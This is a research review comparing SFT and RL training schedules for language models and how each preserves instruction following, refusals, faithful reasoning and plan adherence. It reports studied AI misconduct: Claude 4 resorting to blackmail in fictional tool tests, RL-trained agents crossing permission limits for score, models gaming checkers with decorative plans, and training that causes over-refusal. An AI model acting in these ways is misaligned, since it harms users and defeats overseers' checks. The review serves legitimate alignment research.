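$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\big[(1-s)\nabla_\theta J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,w) + s\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{RL}}(\theta,w)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $s$ is the share given to RL. A second copy of the main weights, $\hat\theta$, takes an RL update only. The adapter then changes in the direction that increases

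$$(1-s)\,J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,w) + s\big[J_{\text{RL}}(\theta,w) - J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)\big]$$

The bracketed difference is the mixed model's reward minus the RL-only copy's. Training the adapter to increase this difference should favor imitation that raises reward. After training, the developer merges the adapter into the main weights, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

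BRIDGE had the highest average on all three models, 2.8 to 4.0 points above the next-best method. This lead is less reliable than its size suggests. On Qwen3-8B-Base, about two thirds of the lead over CHORD comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where, with one answer per problem, BRIDGE solved one more AIME problem and four more AMC problems. On Qwen2.5-3B, BRIDGE took 6.9 hours, compared with 12.3 for SFT-then-RL, but needed about 13 GB more memory per GPU.

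It is also unclear whether selective imitation caused the gain. When Chen and colleagues switched off the adapter's updates, the score on Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 49.9 to 40.3. But this removed both the adapter's ordinary SFT training and the comparison against RL. The adapter's learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a hundred times the rate for the main weights, so BRIDGE may have gained simply by learning faster from the demonstrations. Training the adapter on the SFT objective alone would test this.

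The paper lists a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for all its models. If this includes the SFT stage, the SFT learning rate was a hundredth of the one Limozin and colleagues used, and the SFT-then-RL scores in the table may be too low.

### How far the results extend

SFT-then-RL won the corrected comparison, but it ran each stage only once, so the result isn't evidence for repeated alternation. One of the methods it beat, ReLIFT, alternates between SFT and RL throughout training. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with an initial SFT stage, followed by RL with an SFT update inserted every five or ten steps. These runs averaged 31.5 and 31.4, respectively, slightly below the 32.2 of ordinary SFT-then-RL.

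A full SFT stage after RL can do much more harm. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, RL brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average score of 49.4, and SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions then cut it to 37.4. Adding a KL penalty during SFT raised this only to 38.3. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics score rose after its second SFT stage, but that stage used samples from the RL checkpoint and restarted from the base model.

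Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that mixing might still improve a model that has already had a proper SFT stage. The periodic updates on Qwen2.5-3B tested this idea on a small scale and brought no gain. But they reused the teacher solutions from the initial stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT used a single random seed each, so their exact scores are somewhat uncertain. Even if LUFFY's published score of 50.1 is correct, it is almost seven points below that of the full SFT-then-RL run.

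The ranking changes outside mathematics, where SRFT averaged 62.5 on ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), compared with 59.9 for the full SFT-then-RL run. After corrected SFT, the model scored 24.6 on GPQA, about what guessing among four options would give. Fifty steps of RL raised this to 39.6, but SRFT reached 46.4. The SFT stage did more lasting damage in experiments by Chen and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and then tested it on programming and GPQA. SFT-then-RL averaged 24.8, below both the original model (32.6) and RL alone (35.4), while BRIDGE averaged 38.7.

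Results on agent tasks are also mixed. In *TSRL*, published six months after the bugs became known, fixed-weight mixing scored 11 points higher than SFT-then-RL on the online store task and 2 points lower on household chores.

All these methods trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to the same tasks it was learning through RL, so the two training signals conflicted directly. Anchor examples of refusals or response formats would probably reduce task performance less, just as InstructGPT's pretraining term barely reduced the reward.

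## Which schedule better preserves approved behavior

Reasoning training can more than double a model's mathematics score while halving how often it follows instructions. Benchmarks that grade only the final answer don't measure this loss or show when a plan no longer guides the answer. To judge how well a schedule preserves approved behavior, researchers have to test whether the model follows instructions, refuses harmful requests, writes reasoning that people can read and rely on, and sticks to a plan.

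None of the studies covered here compares joint mixing with repeated SFT and RL stages on any of these four behaviors. Most train a model on one thing and then another, and measure how much of the first training it retains, so they provide only indirect evidence about joint mixing.

### Instructions attached to math problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a set of 420 math problems with one to three extra instructions each, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. A program checks whether each instruction was followed. The best of 23 reasoning models followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the prompts. Four models that the researchers examined closely gave more correct answers that broke an instruction than correct answers that followed them all.

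They then trained Qwen2.5 base models on math in several ways. The SFT data was 18,000 correct solutions by another model, QwQ-32B. One RL run added a reward of 0.1 for marking off the reasoning with special tokens. All results are percentages.

| Training | 1.5B: all instructions followed | 1.5B: math accuracy | 7B: all instructions followed | 7B: math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 1.2 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
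| SFT | 7.9 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT-then-RL | 7.9 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RL alone | 9.5 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| RL alone, with format reward | 11.0 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 24.8 |

SFT caused most of the loss in instruction following. It cut the 7B model's count of fully compliant responses from 67 to 33, and the RL stage that followed changed the count by one. RL alone cut it from 67 to 44. The experiment used base models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so it measures harm to a weak ability rather than to trained behavior. On the math-specialized versions of the same models, no run lost more than nine compliant responses, which could be chance.

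Longer reasoning seems to be part of the cause. When Fu and colleagues continued RL on a small reasoning model, raising the response limit from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens increased accuracy from 28.7% to 39.8% but lowered full compliance from 19.1% to 14.3%. Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could still follow many of the instructions it had missed, but after reasoning at length it failed to apply them without a reminder.

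Joint mixing would need anchor examples that contain long reasoning followed by a compliant answer, because short examples would not train a model to follow an instruction after thousands of tokens of reasoning. A recent RL checkpoint is the natural source for these examples. With them, a small imitation weight might be enough, because RL on prompts without extra instructions does not directly reward ignoring instructions. Staged alternation should also work well here, since a program can filter the samples exactly.

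### Refusals and reasoning training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested safety SFT after reasoning training. They started with s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on long reasoning, and trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every response had the same brief reasoning followed by an immediate refusal. The other, sampled from SafeChain, had long reasoning. Accuracy is the average over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500.

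| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning SFT | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further SFT on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further SFT on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

A separate safety stage can therefore restore refusals, but here the model lost more reasoning ability than it had gained. This is probably because DirectRefusal contained only short reasoning, so the model learned to stop thinking early on ordinary problems too. DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage avoided this risk by including about 600,000 reasoning examples.

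The source of the text also seems to matter. SafeChain's responses came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and training on them lowered a different DeepSeek-R1 model's GPQA score by only 1.0 point, compared with 7.1 for s1.1-32B. But the training also reduced the second DeepSeek-R1 model's rate of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%, and it did not reduce LIMO-32B's rate.

Joint mixing might reduce the loss of reasoning ability, because the reward for correct answers would keep reinforcing reasoning while the model learned to refuse. Huang and colleagues used SFT for safety, and other developers had used SFT to train s1.1-32B to reason, so their results can't show whether joint mixing would help.

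RL on math and code appears to weaken refusals less than SFT on long reasoning. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used five sets of unsafe prompts to test models before and after each kind of training. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after RL and rose by 25 after SFT.

The average makes RL look better than it was for most models, though. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, the only improvements came from two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers 62.6% of the time. The other four RL models got slightly or moderately worse. RL raised the rate of harmful answers from 9.9% to 15.7% in the model trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while two SFT models with the same starting point reached 27.5% and 50.3%. The RL and SFT runs used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate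 the effect of the training method.

Cho and colleagues also work out when RL should leave safety unchanged. For a given prompt, let $s$ be the chance that a particular way of responding is safe, and $g$ the chance that it earns the reward. At the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, the safety rate changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(s,\,e^{g/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the reference model's responses. If safe and unsafe responses succeed equally often, the change is zero. But suppose a model acts safely 73% of the time, safe attempts succeed 50% of the time and unsafe ones 70%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the safety rate falls to 27%.

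*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. Models performed tasks under stated limits on what they were allowed to do, and crossing those limits could raise their score. When permission was restricted, the starting model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. After RL that rewarded only task performance, it did so in 25.0%.

When violations raise reward this much, neither schedule easily preserves approved behavior. Joint mixing would need a large imitation weight, and staged alternation would need a supervised stage after the last RL block to repair the behavior.

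### When other training follows safety training

A safety-trained model may keep its approved behavior during RL without mixed-in imitation or alternating supervised stages. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), earlier safety training could protect a model because it seldom generated harmful responses for RL to reinforce. Base models trained with the same GRPO setup lacked this protection, so it came from the safety training and not from model size. However, the direction of the effect depended on the design of the training environment, so developers can't rely on this protection.

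Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, came closest to comparing simultaneous and staged training, though with DPO instead of outcome RL. Plaut tested agents on 144 simulated tasks that involve using tools. In one, the agent is asked to change a patient's medication but isn't told the dosage, and a safe agent would ask for it before updating the record. Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of recorded attempts, where the preferred attempt was the safer one, the more helpful one, or the one with the better average of its safety and helpfulness scores.

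To measure how much safety survived a later stage of helpfulness training, Plaut used

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

where $S$ and $H$ stand for training on safety and on helpfulness, in the order written. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. The average was 0.84. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training.

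The last stage therefore doesn't always override earlier ones, and whether a behavior persists depends on what each stage teaches. Plaut suggests that a model trained for safety may already be close to a good solution for helpfulness, but acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective.

Across all the runs, gains in safety came with proportional losses in helpfulness. Training on both goals at once did not improve this trade-off, even though the data included attempts that scored well on both. The combined dataset had far fewer pairs than the others, which may have limited the results, and ranking attempts by an average score is different from adding an imitation gradient to RL. Still, mixing may only lead to a different point on a trade-off that staged training also faces.

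*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) includes a closer analogue of anchor data, but in very small networks. The networks first learned acceptable conduct from humans, then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only task completion. Without replay, their violation rate rose from under 1% to 99.9%, passing 99% within five sandbox exposures to each situation. The violation rate of a network that kept replaying its earlier experience stayed at or below 0.01%.

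Joint mixing should behave this way when the anchors cover every situation that matters. Replay also preserved bad habits. After 2,000 rounds of sandbox training followed by 20,000 rounds with humans, the network with replay still committed violations about 10% of the time.

In larger models, the loss is less rapid and the protection less complete. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Before post-training, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on documents about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on math, coding and question answering, with no safety data.

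The copy trained on good documents still gave better answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored similarly, and in agent tests the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. The capability RL did not generally make conduct worse, and scores improved as it went on in every chat test except one about blackmail. But the documents described good conduct in stories and articles, so their effects may differ from those of SFT on demonstrations.

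*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that gains from similar documents and from SFT persisted through later RL. Because this RL rewarded harmless behavior, the result doesn't show whether the gains would persist if RL rewarded only task success.

### Readable reasoning

Readable reasoning can fail by becoming hard to follow, or by staying clear but no longer reflecting how the model reaches its answer. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, cites earlier findings that outcome RL raises accuracy without making written reasoning faithful, and that post-training can weaken the link between reasoning and answer. Yu and colleagues' results were more encouraging when SFT came first, because RL then strengthened the explanations SFT had taught.

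Both schedules should be able to keep reasoning clear. With joint mixing, the model can imitate readable examples throughout RL. With alternating stages, a filter between stages can discard text that rambles or switches language. DeepSeek used such a filter along with a reward for consistent language.

Neither schedule, by itself, trains a model to base its answer on the reasoning it writes. In an ordinary SFT example, the reasoning and the question lead to the same answer, so a model can fit the example equally well by taking the answer from the reasoning or by working it out directly from the question. Imitation could favor using the reasoning if some examples contained altered reasoning followed by the answer that reasoning implies, much like Wang and Zhang's swap test. However, the model would also learn to follow faulty reasoning.

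In staged alternation, a developer could run a swap or truncation test on the checkpoint's samples and keep only those in which the reasoning affected the answer. The text of those samples doesn't show how the checkpoint used it, so if the next SFT stage restarts from a base model, as DeepSeek's did, the new model could learn the same words without relying on them. The developer would have to repeat the test on the finished model. None of the studies covered here has done this under both schedules.

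### Following a plan

Researchers have measured plan-following mostly in finished models. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and Ganhotra, 2026) analyzed 21,120 attempts by programming agents across four language models and eight plan variations. Without a plan, the agents fell back on workflows learned in training, which were often incomplete. The standard plan helped them resolve more issues, and periodic reminders reduced plan violations. But a poor plan was worse than none, and adding early steps that didn't suit the model's own approach could lower performance.

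Keeping a model faithful to every plan is therefore not always desirable. If a developer uses anchor examples with a fixed workflow, the model may retain that workflow instead of the ability to follow whatever plan the user gives. Liu and colleagues recommend teaching that ability. Anchor data for it would pair many plans, including several for the same task, with faithful executions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave models plans taken from human solutions to math problems. The base model's accuracy fell on four of five benchmarks, while RL-trained models mostly held steady or improved slightly. On AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark, one RL-trained model dropped from 50.4% to 47.9%. Steady accuracy could mean that a model followed the plan well or that it ignored the plan and solved the problem its own way, and only measuring adherence could distinguish the two.

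The filter in staged alternation also needs such a measure. If the agent explicitly revises its plan, the rubric in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* has the judge compare later actions with the revised version. Extra steps or retries don't count against the agent unless they displace part of the plan. A cruder filter would reject sensible changes of plan and teach the model to persist with failing plans.

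### What anchors and filters cover

Anchor examples protect behavior on prompts like their own. Kutasov and colleagues give an example from the training of Claude 4, whose safety data consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. The model behaved well in chat but sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where it could use tools. The researchers attribute this mainly to the gap in the safety data rather than to training that rewarded such behavior.

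Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios similar to the tests lowered the rate of misconduct in the tests but not in separate audits of other behavior. A smaller dataset used quite different scenarios, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful advice. With 3 million tokens, it matched the test result of a dataset of about 85 million tokens built from near-copies of the tests, and it performed better in a broader assessment.

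An anchor set that resembles the developer's own tests can make joint mixing look more protective than it is. Varied anchors should help more than extra anchors of the same kind. In the RL experiments, adding tool definitions and varied system prompts to harmful chat requests improved behavior faster, even though the tasks didn't require the tools.

A filter that checks only whether a response makes the right choice cannot select for responses that explain the choice. For one dataset, Kutasov and colleagues used a language model to keep only responses in which Claude refused the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these cut misconduct in the tests only from 22% to 15%. When they sampled the responses with extra instructions about ethics and removed the instructions before training, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude made the right choice in both datasets, but it explained why more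 often in the second.

These results suggest that a model's own text is not always the best training data. Both datasets came from Claude, but Claude learned more from the responses that extra instructions had pushed away from its usual behavior. In the advice dataset, Claude also rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. Leaving out this step raised misconduct to 19%.

Sampling with extra instructions also helps when approved behavior has become rare. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes ThinkSafe, a method that adds an instruction to refuse, samples the model's responses, filters them with a separate safety model and fine-tunes the model on those that pass. If a checkpoint refuses 5% of harmful requests without the instruction and 80% with it, two samples per prompt with the instruction would include at least one refusal 96% of the time, while 16 samples without it would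 do so only 56% of the time. The resulting examples could be used in a repair stage or as fresh anchors during RL.

Training on refusals alone may also teach a model to refuse harmless questions on the same subject. SAFEPATH, another method that *Safety for Whom?* describes, reduces this risk by mixing in harmless examples and applying the loss only to a short opening about safety. The same design would suit an anchor set for joint mixing, because the reward, not the imitation loss, would shape the rest of the response.

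### Rewarding the behavior directly

A developer who can measure a behavior can also reward it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, adding a penalty for violations raised safe completion under restricted permission to 91.7%, compared with 72.9% for the starting model and 25.0% for the model trained on the task alone. The model trained with the penalty also did more authorized work than the starting model. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to choose an imitation weight or pause RL for supervised repairs, but still has to set the size of the penalty.

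Several other studies support this approach for safety. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that RL with a safety reward produced safer models than SFT on SafeChain and two similar datasets, while preserving reasoning performance. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report gains well beyond the training domains, even under adversarial pressure. *SAVeR²* (2026) first uses a short SFT stage to teach a reasoning model to consider safety, so that the model produces suitable responses for the safety rewards to reinforce during RL.

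Rewards have the same coverage problem as anchors, because they act only on prompts that call for the behavior. Kutasov and colleagues got similar effects when they used the same prompts for SFT and for RL with a suitable reward. This suggests that the choice of prompts can matter more than whether training uses imitation or reward.

A more serious objection is that a reward can teach the appearance of a behavior without its substance. Suppose responses that really use their plan are correct 60% of the time, and responses with a decorative plan are correct 70% of the time. An imperfect checker accepts 95% of the real plans and 90% of the decorative ones. If a correct answer earns 1 and passing the check earns $\mu$, real planning earns more only when

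$$0.60 + 0.95\mu > 0.70 + 0.90\mu$$

which requires $\mu > 2$. With a smaller reward, RL keeps moving the model toward decorative plans.

A filter that uses the same checker makes the same mistakes, but they do less harm. If the filter keeps correct responses that pass the check, it lowers the odds of a real plan by about 10% in each round. RL applies the checker at every step and can keep exploiting its errors for thousands of updates. A developer with a weak checker may therefore be safer using it between stages, where people can also read the selected samples. Imitating stored examples involves no checker to exploit, but as with written reasoning, it can preserve words that the model has stopped using.

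How easily a model can fake a behavior depends on what the check measures. The format reward in Fu and colleagues' experiment required only the markers around the reasoning, so a model could earn it whatever it wrote between them. *PilotRL* (2025) also uses another model to judge whether each of an agent's actions matches the current step of a plan. It adds that score to rewards for format and task success. The checks in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* are based on what happened during execution, so a statement of good intentions would not satisfy them.
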